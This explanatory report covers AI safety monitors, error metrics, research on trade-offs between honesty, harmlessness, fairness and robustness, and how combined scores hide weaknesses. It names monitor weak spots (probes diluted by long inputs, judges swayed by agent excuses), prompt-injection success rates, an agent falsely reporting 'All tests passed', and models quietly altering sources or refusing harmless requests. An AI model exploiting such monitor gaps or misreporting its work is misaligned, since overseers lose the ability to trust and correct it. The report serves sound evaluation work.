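# What is traded away when one safety monitor covers many properties

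## What a safety monitor does and how its errors are counted

A safety monitor is a program that watches an AI model and raises an alarm when it detects unwanted behaviour. It may block a request before the model answers, hold back a reply, or stop an agent (a model that takes actions on a computer) before it deletes the wrong files. Developers run monitors because training a model to refuse harmful requests is not reliable enough on its own, as Kramár, Engels and colleagues point out in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026). Developers use the same tools offline to grade a model's answers in tests. *SalamahBench* (2026), a safety evaluation of Arabic language models, describes both uses.

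Unwanted behaviour in a model includes problems as different as lying, giving dangerous help, treating people unequally and giving way under attack. Developers often cover much of this with one monitor or one overall score, which is cheaper to run and easier to report. How much accuracy is lost by merging depends on the monitor's input, the properties it covers and how its errors are counted.

### What monitors read, and the main kinds

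The simplest monitors read the text of the user's request, the model's reply, or both. If the model is an agent, a monitor can also read the log of its actions, such as the commands it ran. *Monitoring Monitorability* lists two more sources: the reasoning that many current models write before they answer, and the model's activations, which are long lists of numbers the model computes at every token (a word or piece of a word).

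A guard model is a language model or text classifier trained to label requests and replies as safe or unsafe. The standard output of one current example, NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Model* (2026), has up to three lines: a verdict on the user's message, a verdict on the reply, and the categories of harm involved. In NVIDIA's worked example, a user sends a photograph and asks how to steal money from the place it shows. If the chatbot refuses, the expected output labels the user's message unsafe and the reply safe, and gives the category "Illegal Activity". If the chatbot instead gives a plan involving a disguise and a fake ID, both verdicts are unsafe and the category "Fraud/Deception" is added.

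That output contains no score. Llama Guard 3, Meta's guard model, doesn't give one either. According to Mozilla.ai's reference page *Llama Guard*, its output is either "safe", or "unsafe" with category codes from S1 (violent crimes) to S14 (code interpreter abuse). The classifier in *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) gives a score with each category code, and an operator can set a separate cutoff for each of its seven categories, which isn't possible with a verdict alone.

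A probe is a much smaller monitor than a language model. Its developers collect labeled example texts, run them through the model they want to watch, and save the activations. They then fit weights that turn those activations into a number between 0 and 1, and the probe raises an alarm when the number passes a cutoff. The watched model computes its activations anyway, so the probe adds very little computation. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind built probes that matched the accuracy of large language-model monitors with less than a ten-thousandth of the computation.

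The third kind is a general language model used as a judge. It needs no special training, only written instructions and the material to assess. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one that checks the riskier actions of the company's coding agent before they run. The judge sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but Anthropic removes the agent's commentary because a persuasive excuse could sway the verdict. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a later experiment in which this judge blocked 89% of the dangerous commands planted in coding sessions, while the 1,053 paid testers who faced the same commands stopped 13.6%.

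Judges are expensive, though, so developers often combine them with probes. In the Google DeepMind system, the probe classifies the clear cases and passes the uncertain ones, about 8% of the total, to a language model. Together they made fewer errors than either did alone, but the margins of error were wide.

### Four properties

**Honesty** is about whether a model's claims match what it judges to be true. *Honesty Testing of LLMs and AI Agents* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a violation as an explicit claim that conflicts with the system's own judgement at the time, in a setting that calls for faithful reporting. In the paper's example, an agent runs a set of software tests, writes in its reasoning that one test failed, and then reports "All tests passed." An invented citation that the model believes is real is a mistake but not a lie. A monitor for honesty therefore needs evidence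 of what the model judged, which the facts alone don't provide. If the log shows a failed test but no record of the agent's reasoning survives, the paper calls the honesty verdict inconclusive.

**Harmfulness** concerns content that could hurt someone or help someone do harm. The robbery plan in NVIDIA's example is harmful whether or not the chatbot that supplies it believes the plan would work.

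**Bias** means that a model treats people differently because of who they appear to be. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) gave five language models 2,484 résumés in male and female versions with identical work history, education and skills, and asked for salary estimates. The male versions had the higher average under every combination of model and recruiter role, by between 1% and 3%. For GPT-4o-mini acting as an ordinary recruiter, the gap was $899. But the versions also differed in wording ("technical" for the man, "understanding" for the woman), which accounts for a good part of the gap. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) varied only the name, across hiring, lending and medical triage. None of their 36 planned comparisons showed a statistically significant difference after correction.

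Whatever the true size of the effect, this kind of bias is visible only when two outputs are compared. Each salary estimate looks reasonable by itself, so a monitor that reads one reply at a time has nothing to flag.

**Robustness** is the ability to keep behaving as intended when someone attacks the system or the inputs change. A common failure is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file and the agent follows them. In July 2026, the testing firm Trajectory Labs ran 72 such scenarios ten times each on coding agents. When OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had full access and no reviewer, the attacks succeeded in 19% of attempts. Anthropic, an OpenAI competitor, commissioned the test.

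Bias and robustness are also properties of the monitor. A monitor is biased if it flags harmless messages from one group of writers more often than those from another, even when the chatbot behind it treats everyone alike. It is fragile if changing the form of the input makes it less accurate. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues give one reason in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*. A simple probe averages over all tokens, so a few dangerous lines have little effect on its score for a long document. A "robustness" figure may therefore describe a chatbot that resists attacks or a monitor that still catches them, and a system can have one without the other.

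### Two ways of merging

Developers can train a single detector to check several properties. In *GLiGuard*, Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues (2026) trained one small model to decide whether a request is safe, whether a reply is safe, whether the reply is a refusal, which of 14 kinds of harm a text contains, and which of 11 jailbreak strategies (tricks for getting past a model's refusals) a prompt uses. Training adds up the errors on all the tasks and adjusts one shared set of parameters to reduce the total. It can therefore increase the error on a rare category if it reduces the error on a common one by more.

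Another option is to measure each property separately and then combine the results. In *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, Artificial Analysis scored a range of guard models on three test sets and reported each model's simple average as the main result. Grades for whole AI systems are calculated in a similar way. Combining the scores doesn't change the detectors, and anyone who has the separate scores can use those instead of the average.

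Many systems both identify categories of harm and give an overall verdict. Fixed rules combine GLiGuard's outputs into one verdict. A prompt counts as unsafe if the safety task labels it unsafe or the harm task finds any category of harm. Compared with the safety task alone, this kind of rule can only add alarms, so it keeps every violation the safety task caught but can add false alarms from the harm task. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), another guard model, predicts a policy category with each verdict, but its published scores use only the safe or unsafe label.

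### Counting errors

Suppose a monitor reads 10,000 messages, of which 100 are real violations. It raises 179 alarms, and 80 of them are right.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violation | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Acceptable | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |
| Total | 179 | 9,821 | 10,000 |

Four numbers summarise this table.

- Recall is the share of violations that the monitor flags: 80 / 100 = 80%.
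- The false positive rate is the share of acceptable messages that it flags: 99 / 9,900 = 1%.
- Precision is the share of alarms that are right: 80 / 179 = 45%.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which here gives 0.57. It is high only when both are high.

Accuracy alone is of little use here. This monitor classifies 98.8% of the messages correctly, but a monitor that never raised an alarm would classify 99% correctly.

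More than half the alarms are false even though the false positive rate is only 1%, because acceptable messages outnumber violations 99 to 1. Precision depends heavily on the base rate, which is the share of violations in the traffic. If one message in a thousand were a violation, the same recall and false positive rate would give a precision of about 7%. Test sets usually contain a far larger share of violations than that. In ToxicChat, which consists of real requests to a public chatbot, roughly 7% of prompts are toxic, and in XSTest, a hand-written set, 200 of the 450 prompts are unsafe. On a set with XSTest's mix, the monitor in the table would reach a precision of 98% and an F1 of 0.88, about 50% higher than its F1 at the 1% base rate, with no change in its recall or false positive rate.

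Recall and the false positive rate don't change with the base rate, but they do depend on which cases the testers chose, so a false positive rate means very little unless the test set is named. Mozilla.ai's page *WildGuard* reports that WildGuard, a guard model from the Allen Institute for AI, has a false positive rate of 1.2% on XSTest's safe prompts and 79% on OR-Bench, which has many harmless prompts that look dangerous.

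### Common and rare categories

The same 100 violations could include 90 from a common category, such as harassment, and 10 from a rare one, such as help with weapons. We assume that each alarm names one category and that the correct alarms name the right one.

| Category | Violations | Caught | False alarms | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 90 | 79 | 90 | 88% | 0.61 |
| Rare | 10 | 1 | 9 | 10% | 0.10 |
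| Pooled | 100 | 80 | 99 | 80% | 0.57 |

Micro F1 is calculated from all the cases pooled together, so it is the 0.57 in the bottom row. Macro F1 is the average of the categories' F1 scores, with each category weighted equally, or (0.61 + 0.10) / 2 = 0.36. If the monitor caught all ten rare violations with no new false alarms, micro F1 would rise only from 0.57 to 0.62, while macro F1 would rise from 0.36 to 0.65.

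Macro F1 can be unreliable when one class is rare. With only ten rare cases, catching one more raises it from 0.36 to 0.40, and that could easily be luck.

The same choice comes up when averaging over test sets. Artificial Analysis weighted its test sets equally, which kept ToxicChat, with 5,083 of the 7,232 prompts, from dominating the final score but gave XSTest's 450 prompts a third of it. Zaratiana and colleagues report macro-averaged F1 for GLiGuard, but the benchmarks behind it test only whether a text is harmful, so the figure doesn't measure how well GLiGuard detects each of the 14 categories of harm.

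### Thresholds and AUROC

Most monitors compute a score for each message and flag the message if the score is above a threshold. For example, three violations might score 0.95, 0.80 and 0.40, and four acceptable messages 0.70, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10. A threshold of 0.5, a common default, catches two of the three violations and raises one false alarm. Both 0.75 and 0.35 are better here, since 0.75 catches the same two violations with no false alarms and 0.35 catches all three with one. Each threshold gives an operating point, which is a pair of recall and false positive rate.

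Anthropic published error rates for its judge of agent actions at two operating points. A quick filter instructed to favor blocking stopped 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. When a slower second check reviewed the actions the filter flagged, the system stopped 0.4% of ordinary actions but missed 17% of dangerous ones, or about nine of the 52 in the test. Using one threshold for several kinds of harm sets this trade-off for all of them at once.

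AUROC is the chance that a random violation scores higher than a random acceptable case, so it doesn't depend on a threshold. The seven messages above form twelve such pairs. The violation scores higher in all but one, where it scores 0.40 and the acceptable message scores 0.70, so the AUROC is 11/12, or 0.92. Random guessing would give 0.5.

AUROC is the area under a curve that plots recall against the false positive rate as the threshold falls. In the traffic described earlier, a false positive rate of 10% would mean 990 false alarms against at most 100 real violations. Few operators could accept that, so only the far left of the curve matters to them. Yet the part below a 1% false positive rate can contribute at most 0.01 to the area. Cunningham and colleagues consider ordinary AUROC unreliable for this reason. They measured the area only between false positive rates of 0.1% and 10%, on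 a logarithmic scale that gives the range from 0.1% to 1% as much weight as the range from 1% to 10%.

A simpler remedy is to compare recall at a capped false positive rate. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) compared a probe with a language model that read the text of agent sessions, after calibrating both to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions. The probe caught 93.1% of the harmful passages and the language model caught 72.7%. The harmless sessions in the calibration set were hard to classify, so the false positive rate on everyday traffic could be quite different from 5%.

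## Whether honesty, harmlessness, fairness and robustness pull against each other in models

An overall score for several properties loses little information if the properties improve and worsen together. But if a change makes a model both more truthful and more likely to help with dangerous requests, the gain and the loss can cancel out in the score. Researchers look for such conflicts by steering (altering a model's activations while it runs) and by comparing models before and after training. Most of their controlled experiments use open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, much smaller than the leading commercial models.

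### How steering exposes side effects

Suppose researchers want a model to hallucinate less, or state fewer invented things as fact. They run it on correct answers and on invented ones and compare the activations. The difference gives a direction d, a list of numbers that points from one kind of answer towards the other. While the model writes, they change its activations from v to v + αd. The sign and size of α determine which kind of answer becomes more common and by how much. This takes no retraining, so researchers can quickly change one property and see what else changes.

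Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *SteeringSafety*, applied five steering methods to three models: Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B (the last number is the size in billions of parameters). The methods differ in how they find the direction and where in the model they apply it. The researchers then measured behaviour on 18 datasets in nine groups:

- refusal of harmful requests
- explicit bias, which means agreeing with toxic statements about a group of people
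- implicit bias, which means relying on stereotypes to answer a question
- intrinsic hallucination, such as contradicting a text that the user supplied
- extrinsic hallucination, which means making unsupported claims about the world
- social behaviours: sycophancy (agreeing with users to please them), favouring particular brands, posing as human and prolonging conversations
- reasoning
- epistemic integrity, which covers common misconceptions and quietly changing the meaning of a text while rewording it
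- normative judgement, which covers everyday morality and political views

They steered the first five. They tried to improve the models on hallucination and bias, but they weakened refusal to see how the models would hold up against an attacker. They didn't try to strengthen refusal because earlier work had found that this makes a model refuse everything.

Two formulas summarise each experiment. If y is a score between 0 and 1 before steering and y′ is the score afterwards, then

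Effectiveness = the average of (y′ − y) / (1 − y) over the datasets for the steered property

Entanglement = the square root of the average of (y′ − y)² over all the other datasets

For example, steering might raise accuracy on a hallucination test from 0.60 to 0.70. The room for improvement was 0.40, so the effectiveness is 0.10 / 0.40 = 0.25. If the scores on four other datasets change by −0.20, −0.04, 0 and +0.02, the squares of the changes average 0.0105, and the entanglement is the square root of that, about 0.10 or 10 percentage points. The average size of the four changes is 6.5 points, but squaring gives the large drop more weight.

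Squaring also removes the sign, so an improvement counts as much as a loss. Siu and colleagues therefore calculated what share of the squared changes was harmful. In the example, that share is 0.0416 / 0.0420, or 99%.

### What moved and what didn't

In their standard setting, Siu and colleagues rejected any steering that too strongly changed the model's replies to ordinary instructions. The table gives the entanglement in percentage points across the three models and five methods, with the harmful share in brackets. It leaves out political views, where neither direction counts as harm.

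| Behaviour affected | When steering against hallucination | When steering against bias |
|---|---|---|
| Normative judgement | 6.9 (90%) | 3.4 (93%) |
| Social behaviours | 4.2 (62%) | 3.7 (67%) |
| Epistemic integrity | 3.1 (61%) | 3.1 (76%) |
| Bias | 2.9 (83%) | – |
| Hallucination | – | 2.2 (52%) |
| Reasoning | 1.1 (91%) | 0.8 (85%) |
| Refusal | 0.8 (70%) | 0.7 (87%) |

Reasoning hardly changed, so a developer who checked only for lost ability would have approved nearly all of these changes. Social behaviours were the most vulnerable overall, and in the worst case they degraded by 76%. Some of the smaller changes may be noise, because each social behaviour has only about 110 test prompts, compared with 448 to 1,000 for the tests of reasoning, bias and morality. The entanglement measure also squares changes, so random changes in either direction increase it.

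Weakening refusal had the widest side effects. Its entanglement with social behaviours was about three times as large as the figures in the table, and the models became more sycophantic. Moral judgement often got worse too, but this depended on the model. Llama became much more biased and less accurate about right and wrong, while Qwen barely changed on either.

Some side effects had no consistent direction. To measure political views, the researchers paired left-leaning and right-leaning statements and recorded which ones the model agreed with. Steering against hallucination moved Llama's answers to the right by up to 25% and Gemma's to the left by up to 28%.

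Trade-offs occurred even within a single property. In Qwen, reducing implicit bias sometimes increased explicit bias. Steering Llama towards better moral judgement raised its score by up to 21.2%. With two of the methods, Llama also contradicted supplied texts less often, but it showed more implicit and explicit bias and made more unsupported claims about the world.

That last experiment helped two properties at once, and such gains are fairly common. Of the 990 side effects that Siu and colleagues could classify, 343 were improvements, 515 were harmful and 132 were zero. The harmful effects were larger and accounted for 84.3% of the sum of squared effects. Much of this came from experiments that weakened refusal, which were attacks to begin with, but the harmful share is still about 79% without them.

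Dropping the check on ordinary replies made steering against hallucination stronger, but often more than doubled the entanglement. The researchers then tried to limit the entanglement by steering only when a prompt's activations resembled those of the prompts they wanted to affect. For hallucination, this was usually the most effective setting, and it added little entanglement. It worked badly for bias, because the test questions look so much like ordinary instructions that the steering switched on when it shouldn't have. Even for hallucination, conditional steering made Llama partly willing to answer harmful requests and far more explicitly biased.

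### Truthfulness and refusal

In the standard setting, steering against hallucination changed refusal by less than one percentage point. Two other studies found very large changes in opposite directions.

Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, audited a method used during fine-tuning (further training on a smaller dataset). The method uses a persona vector, which is a steering direction for a character trait, such as a tendency to hallucinate. Developers add the vector to the model's activations while training it on data that would otherwise teach it the trait, then remove the vector after training. Because the vector already supplies the trait, the model's parameters need to change less towards the trait to fit the data.

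Tang and colleagues trained three models on hallucination data, with steering strengths from 0 to 3, and measured how often each model complied with harmful requests from the HarmBench test.

| Model | Compliance, no steering | Compliance, strength 3 | Hallucination score, strength 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.0% | 22.0% | 94.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.3% | 4.4% | 77.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 91.2% | 6.3% | 70.0% |

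Compliance fell by 39 to 85 points, much more than hallucination did. Scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, varied by at most 2.1 points in any series of runs. An earlier recommendation of this method had relied on MMLU scores, which did not reveal the change in refusal.

These results don't show that a more truthful model is safer. Training on the hallucination data had itself made the models comply with harmful requests. After training on sycophancy data, the same models complied with only 8%, 20% and 48% of those requests. Much of the steering effect may therefore come from undoing damage done by the hallucination training. Each point is also a single run, and the two Qwen models still complied with roughly 25% to 43% of XSTest's unsafe prompts when their compliance on HarmBench was close to zero.

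Steering against sycophancy had smaller effects, and their direction differed between tests. On Llama, compliance rose from 8.2% to 11.9% on HarmBench and fell from 8.5% to about 6.5% on XSTest. On the larger Qwen model, compliance began and ended at 48% on HarmBench but rose from 42% to 59% on XSTest. A robustness score can therefore rise or fall depending on which harmful requests the testers chose.

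Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues (2025), in *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment*, steered an intact model, Llama-3-8B, towards truthful answers. Before steering, the model answered 14.4% of questions correctly on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and complied with 0.8% of the harmful requests in the paper's main test. These figures rose to 15.6% and 2.2% at steering strength 2, 20.2% and 27.9% at strength 3, and 26.1% and 74.8% at strength 5. Two published methods for making models more truthful also weakened refusal in this model.

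A good part of the contradiction comes from the models' different starting points. Tang and colleagues worked on models that had lost much of their refusal behaviour and could regain it, while Mahmoud and colleagues' model had almost no room to improve. The strength of the steering also matters. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment, the conflict is small up to strength 2 and then grows abruptly, which fits the tiny effect Siu and colleagues found when they excluded the more disruptive interventions.

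Ordinary fine-tuning can produce a similar conflict. When Mahmoud and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on harmless commonsense questions, its compliance with harmful requests rose from 0.77% to 9.23%. A lighter form of training that changes fewer parameters raised it to 2.88%. To prevent this, they identified a set of directions S in the activations that the model uses for refusal. At each training step they took the planned update g and subtracted its projection onto S, the part that would have disturbed those directions:

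g⊥ = g − Π(g)

With this change, compliance was 0.58%. Accuracy on the commonsense questions was 82.7%, slightly above the 80.8% from the lighter training, and one TruthfulQA score rose from 34.8 to 36.5. Average accuracy across all the reasoning tasks was about one point lower than with the lighter training. Nearly all of the conflict was avoidable, at least for this model.

### Less flattery and less agreement with the truth

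To test whether a developer could remove sycophancy without losing anything of value, Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, gave Llama-3-8B both sides of 25 topics. For example, the user claims in one conversation that cats are better than dogs, and in another that dogs are better than cats. A model that agrees both times is following the user. Other topics were factual, such as whether the Earth is flat or round, so agreeing with one side is correct.

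Before steering, the model agreed 93% of the time on topics where it sided with whoever was speaking, and 96% of the time with correct statements of fact. Buchan then steered it towards disagreement. Sycophantic agreement fell by 89%, but agreement with true statements also fell, by 14% to 20% depending on the analysis, and the model became less willing to affirm that the moon landing was real. A test that used only false statements would not have shown this drop, because the model already rejected nearly all of them.

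The results depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. Buchan's main prompt asked the model to chat as a friend. With a neutral prompt, sycophantic agreement was only 5% before any steering, which left little to reduce. Steering at half the main strength still cut agreement with true statements from 100% to 70%, compared with a drop of 3% under the friendly prompt. This is a case study of one model. On a second model, Mistral-7B, the same steering reduced sycophantic agreement only from 96% to 85%, too little for a useful test of what else it affected.

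### Conflicts created by training

Steering is an artificial intervention, but every commercial chatbot is trained to be helpful and safe. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of replies and training makes the preferred kind more likely. In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024) applied RLHF to four models with up to 7 billion parameters, using a public dataset of preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. On average, performance on an ethics test improved by 31%, but stereotype bias rose by 150%, leaks of private information by 12%, and truthfulness fell by 25%. Toxicity hardly changed.

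Several of these changes may have one cause. In the bias test, the model must answer whether it agrees with a stereotype, and each "yes" counts as bias. In the ethics test, it must answer whether an action is immoral, and each "yes" counts as correct because all the actions are wrong. A model that had only learned to answer yes more often would therefore look both more biased and more ethical. Li and colleagues suggest sycophancy as the reason for the increase in bias, and readiness to comply with requests as a reason for the leaks.

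Later work, including *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), also examines how training affects sycophancy. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports that training for warmth also makes models more sycophantic. The replies used for training were rewritten in a warmer style under instructions to keep every factual detail the same, so the training wasn't meant to teach anything false.

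Privacy can suffer from training unrelated to it. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) examines a version of Llama-3-8B fine-tuned for helpfulness, alongside the original model. In 50 scenarios, it compares the probability of a reply that protects someone's information with that of a reply that leaks it. In the original model's last layers, the protective reply was more probable. Fine-tuning removed much of this difference but left the model's general abilities largely intact.

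Honesty and harmlessness can also conflict in the task itself. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) tested models on source documents that contained false or harmful claims. The models overrode the content they were supposed to report without saying so, and more capable models did so more. The paper traces the behaviour to post-training, the stage that includes RLHF. A monitor that looked only for harmful text would have nothing to flag in such a reply, even though the reply misleads the reader about the source.

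Training a model to reason at length before answering also has side effects. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) found that reasoning models produced more toxic output than the ordinary chat models they were compared with.

### Fairness and privacy

In *The Tug of War Within*, Qian, Liu and colleagues (2024) studied a conflict between privacy and fairness. The tasks themselves don't seem to conflict, since a model can protect personal information and avoid stereotypes at once. They measured the share of sensitive requests that a model handled appropriately, according to an automated judge. In early experiments, training for privacy made models worse at fairness. They then added an equal number of fairness examples to the training data, and the "trained" columns below show the results. Their alternative, SPIN, finds the individual parameters that matter most for both properties and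 sets them to zero, except those that general abilities depend on.

| Model | Fairness: original | Trained | SPIN | Privacy: original | Trained | SPIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| Llama2-7B | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.84 |

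Three models became better at privacy and worse at fairness, and Llama2 became worse at both. Fairness fell even though the training data taught it directly, so a trade-off with privacy can't fully explain the drop. The data or the training procedure may itself have made the models less fair.

SPIN improved both properties in all four models and left general abilities roughly unchanged. Qian and colleagues take this as evidence that the shared parameters caused the conflict. However, they found that the altered models used phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot" more often. Part of the gain may be general caution, which a judge would reward on both tests.

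### Caution and harmless requests

A generally cautious model may refuse harmless requests. *aiXamine* (2026), which covers more than 120 models and 46 tests, reports that stronger safety enforcement increases this over-refusal. It also reports that privacy was almost unrelated to the other properties.

*The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) seems to contradict the first of these findings. Across 21 models, over-refusal had almost no correlation with compliance with harmful requests (r = −0.032). Airavata refused 40.7% of harmless prompts and still complied with 11.7% of harmful ones, while several other models complied with almost no harmful prompts and refused far fewer harmless ones. But the models differ in how well they were trained. One developer may do better than another on both measures, and each may still face a trade-off when it adjusts its own model.

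Better training data can reduce that trade-off too. Examples that teach refusal usually contain a stock refusal followed by a reason. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) removed the stock refusals and trained models on the reasons alone. Those models refused fewer harmless requests and were rarely less safe. The stock phrases had apparently taught models to react to superficial cues in a prompt.

### Shared features as a possible cause

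Many of these researchers suspect that models store different properties in overlapping parts of their activations. A model has more concepts to represent than it has separate dimensions, so it may pack several into the same space, an arrangement called superposition. Changing one would then affect the others. Each model would pack its concepts differently, which could also explain why side effects vary so much between models.

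The idea that shared components cause these conflicts remains a hypothesis. Siu and colleagues present it as one, and their measurements don't depend on it. Mahmoud and colleagues have more direct evidence. They found attention heads (components that pass information between tokens) that contribute to both false answers and refusals, and disabling these heads weakened refusal. This shows that the heads matter for refusal in one model, but not that shared heads cause the conflicts elsewhere.

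Buchan found that sycophantic agreement and factual agreement occupied largely separate regions of Llama-3-8B's activations. But the steering direction overlapped about equally with both, so the side effect of steering came as much from a crude direction as from any mixing inside the model. Monitors only need to read activations, so a probe might be able to distinguish two properties that simple steering can't change separately.

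### Which conflicts are consistent

The most consistent conflict is between pleasing the user and nearly every other property. In several independent studies, training models for helpfulness or warmth made them more sycophantic, less reliable or worse at protecting private information, although some of the tests partly measure a tendency to say yes. Siu and colleagues also found that weakening refusal affected social behaviours more than any other group in all three sizes of Qwen model they tested, from 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. Steering barely changed reasoning scores in any model, so those scores are a poor indicator of damage to other properties.

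Whether and how much truthfulness and refusal conflict depends on the method. The conflict was negligible under mild steering and severe under strong steering, but refusal improved in Tang and colleagues' experiments. Political shifts and trade-offs between kinds of bias depend on the model. Fairness and privacy moved in opposite directions in three of the four models that Qian and colleagues trained, but both improved with a different method. A developer can't predict the direction of these effects and has to measure each property again after every change to the model.

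## What an overall score conceals

Testing a system for honesty, harmlessness, fairness and robustness produces four scores, but deciding whether to release or buy it requires a single answer. Testers therefore often combine the scores with a formula. The formula determines whether a high score on one property can make up for a low score on another, and two reasonable formulas can rank the same systems in opposite orders.

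### Five ways to combine scores

Suppose testers score three systems on each property by the percentage of test cases each one handles acceptably.

| | System A | System B | System C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 98 | 90 | 80 | |
| Harmlessness | 96 | 88 | 79 | |
| Fairness | 94 | 86 | 77 | |
| Robustness | 40 | 60 | 76 | |
| Mean | 82.0 | 81.0 | 78.0 | A |
| Geometric mean | 77.1 | 80.0 | 78.0 | B |
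| Worst score | 40 | 60 | 76 | C |
| Pooled violation rate | 43.2% | 31.6% | 23.2% | C |
| Pass marks | fails | passes | fails | B |

A weighted mean multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the results. Here every property has a weight of 25%, so a point gained on one cancels a point lost on another. System A trails C by 36 points on robustness but leads by a total of 52 on the other three properties, so its overall score is higher. Small changes to the weights can change which system ranks first. If robustness counts for 30% and the other properties share the rest equally, B ranks first, and if it counts for 40%, C does.

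The pooled violation rate is total violations divided by total test cases, so it weights each property's rate by that property's share of the cases. In the table, 700 of the 1,000 cases are attacks, and each of the other properties has 100. With 250 cases per property, A would have the lowest pooled rate, at 18%. C has the lowest pooled rate in the table only because the testers wrote more attacks, even if nobody decided that robustness mattered most.

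The geometric mean multiplies the four scores and takes the fourth root:

G = (x₁ × x₂ × x₃ × x₄)^(1/4)

A geometric mean responds to percentage changes, so a very low score pulls it down sharply. If monitor A raised its robustness score from 40 to 44, that would be a 10% increase. To gain as much from honesty, it would have to raise that score from 98 to 107.8, which is impossible. High scores can still make up for a low one, but less and less as the low score approaches zero, and a single zero makes the overall score zero.

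Judging each system by its worst score allows no such trade. It also ignores nearly everything else, so B could reach 100 on honesty, harmlessness and fairness and still lose to C. The rule also treats 76 on one test as equal to 76 on another. If one test is much harder than the rest, the worst score mostly measures performance on that test.

Setting a separate pass mark for each property avoids this assumption. The marks in the table are 85 for honesty and harmlessness, 80 for fairness and 50 for robustness. System A fails on robustness, and System C fails on everything else. But somebody has to justify the marks, and the buyer needs another way to choose if several systems pass or none do.

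### What Arrow's theorem implies for rankings

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no rule for combining rankings can meet four modest-sounding conditions at once. The rule takes several rankings of three or more options and produces one overall ranking. It should

- work for any set of rankings
- put X above Y if every ranking does
- order X and Y using only how the rankings order those two, regardless of other options
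- not let one fixed ranking decide every result.

Arrow's theorem about voting also applies to tests that rank AI systems. Suppose X beats Y on three of five tests, and a tester ranks systems by their average position. X averages 1.4 and Y averages 1.6, so X comes first. The tester then adds a third system, Z, which finishes just behind Y on every test and therefore ahead of X on the two tests X lost. X's average position worsens to 1.8 while Y's stays at 1.6, so Y now comes first even though neither X nor Y has changed.

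The theorem concerns rules that use only the order of the systems on each test, so it doesn't show that every overall score is arbitrary or inconsistent. A mean of scores also uses the distances between them, and with a fixed scale and fixed weights, adding Z can't change the order of X and Y. Taking a mean requires a judgement about how many points of honesty are worth one point of robustness. If nobody can defend that judgement, the mean has no firm basis, and using scores instead of ranks doesn't solve the problem.

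Arrow's condition that no single voter may dictate the result is also less compelling for tests than for voters. Letting one voter decide every election is unfair, but a hospital might reasonably let one test of dangerous medical advice override all the others. If one system is better on every test, the theorem gives no reason to doubt that it should rank first.

### A near tie in TrustGen

*On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (Huang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) introduces TrustGen, a benchmark that scores language models in seven areas and averages the results with equal weights. The models tested date from 2024 or earlier. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the early reasoning model o1-preview, received almost the same overall score.

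| | GPT-4o | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | 64.01 | 67.96 |
| Safety | 93.65 | 95.80 |
| Fairness | 80.28 | 76.67 |
| Privacy | 80.28 | 90.59 |
| Robustness | 99.04 | 94.00 |
| Ethics | 78.46 | 68.81 |
| Advanced AI risk | 82.77 | 80.59 |
| Average | 82.64 | 82.06 |

The averages differ by 0.6 points, but o1-preview is about 4 points better on truthfulness and 10 points worse on ethics. A buyer who cared mainly about one of these would have a clear preference, which the averages don't reflect.

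GPT-4o has the same score for privacy as for fairness, and the two scores are also identical for 15 of the other 18 models. Two different tests are very unlikely to match to the second decimal place that often, so this is almost certainly a copying error. The published averages include the repeated figures. Without the privacy scores, GPT-4o averages 83.0 and o1-preview 80.6, so their near tie depends on the least reliable numbers in the table, which a reader can't tell from the averages alone.

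Even with equal weights, the seven areas influence the ranking unequally because scores vary more in some areas than in others. Scores for advanced AI risk range from 55.7 to 90.6 across the 19 models, while truthfulness scores range only from 58.5 to 68.2, so differences in advanced AI risk can separate the models' averages far more. For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet averages four points less than GPT-4o, but only about a quarter of a point less when advanced AI risk is left out.

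Ranking the models by their worst score wouldn't solve this, because it would mostly rank them by truthfulness. Truthfulness is the lowest score for 17 of the 19 models, perhaps because those tests are harder.

Which of TrustGen's image generators ranks first depends on how their scores are combined. CogView-3-Plus has the highest mean, 75.0, compared with 72.5 for DALL-E 3, but its safety score is only 71, compared with DALL-E 3's 94. DALL-E 3 leads if models are ranked by their lowest score, 44.8 to 32.1. The two models' geometric means are almost equal.

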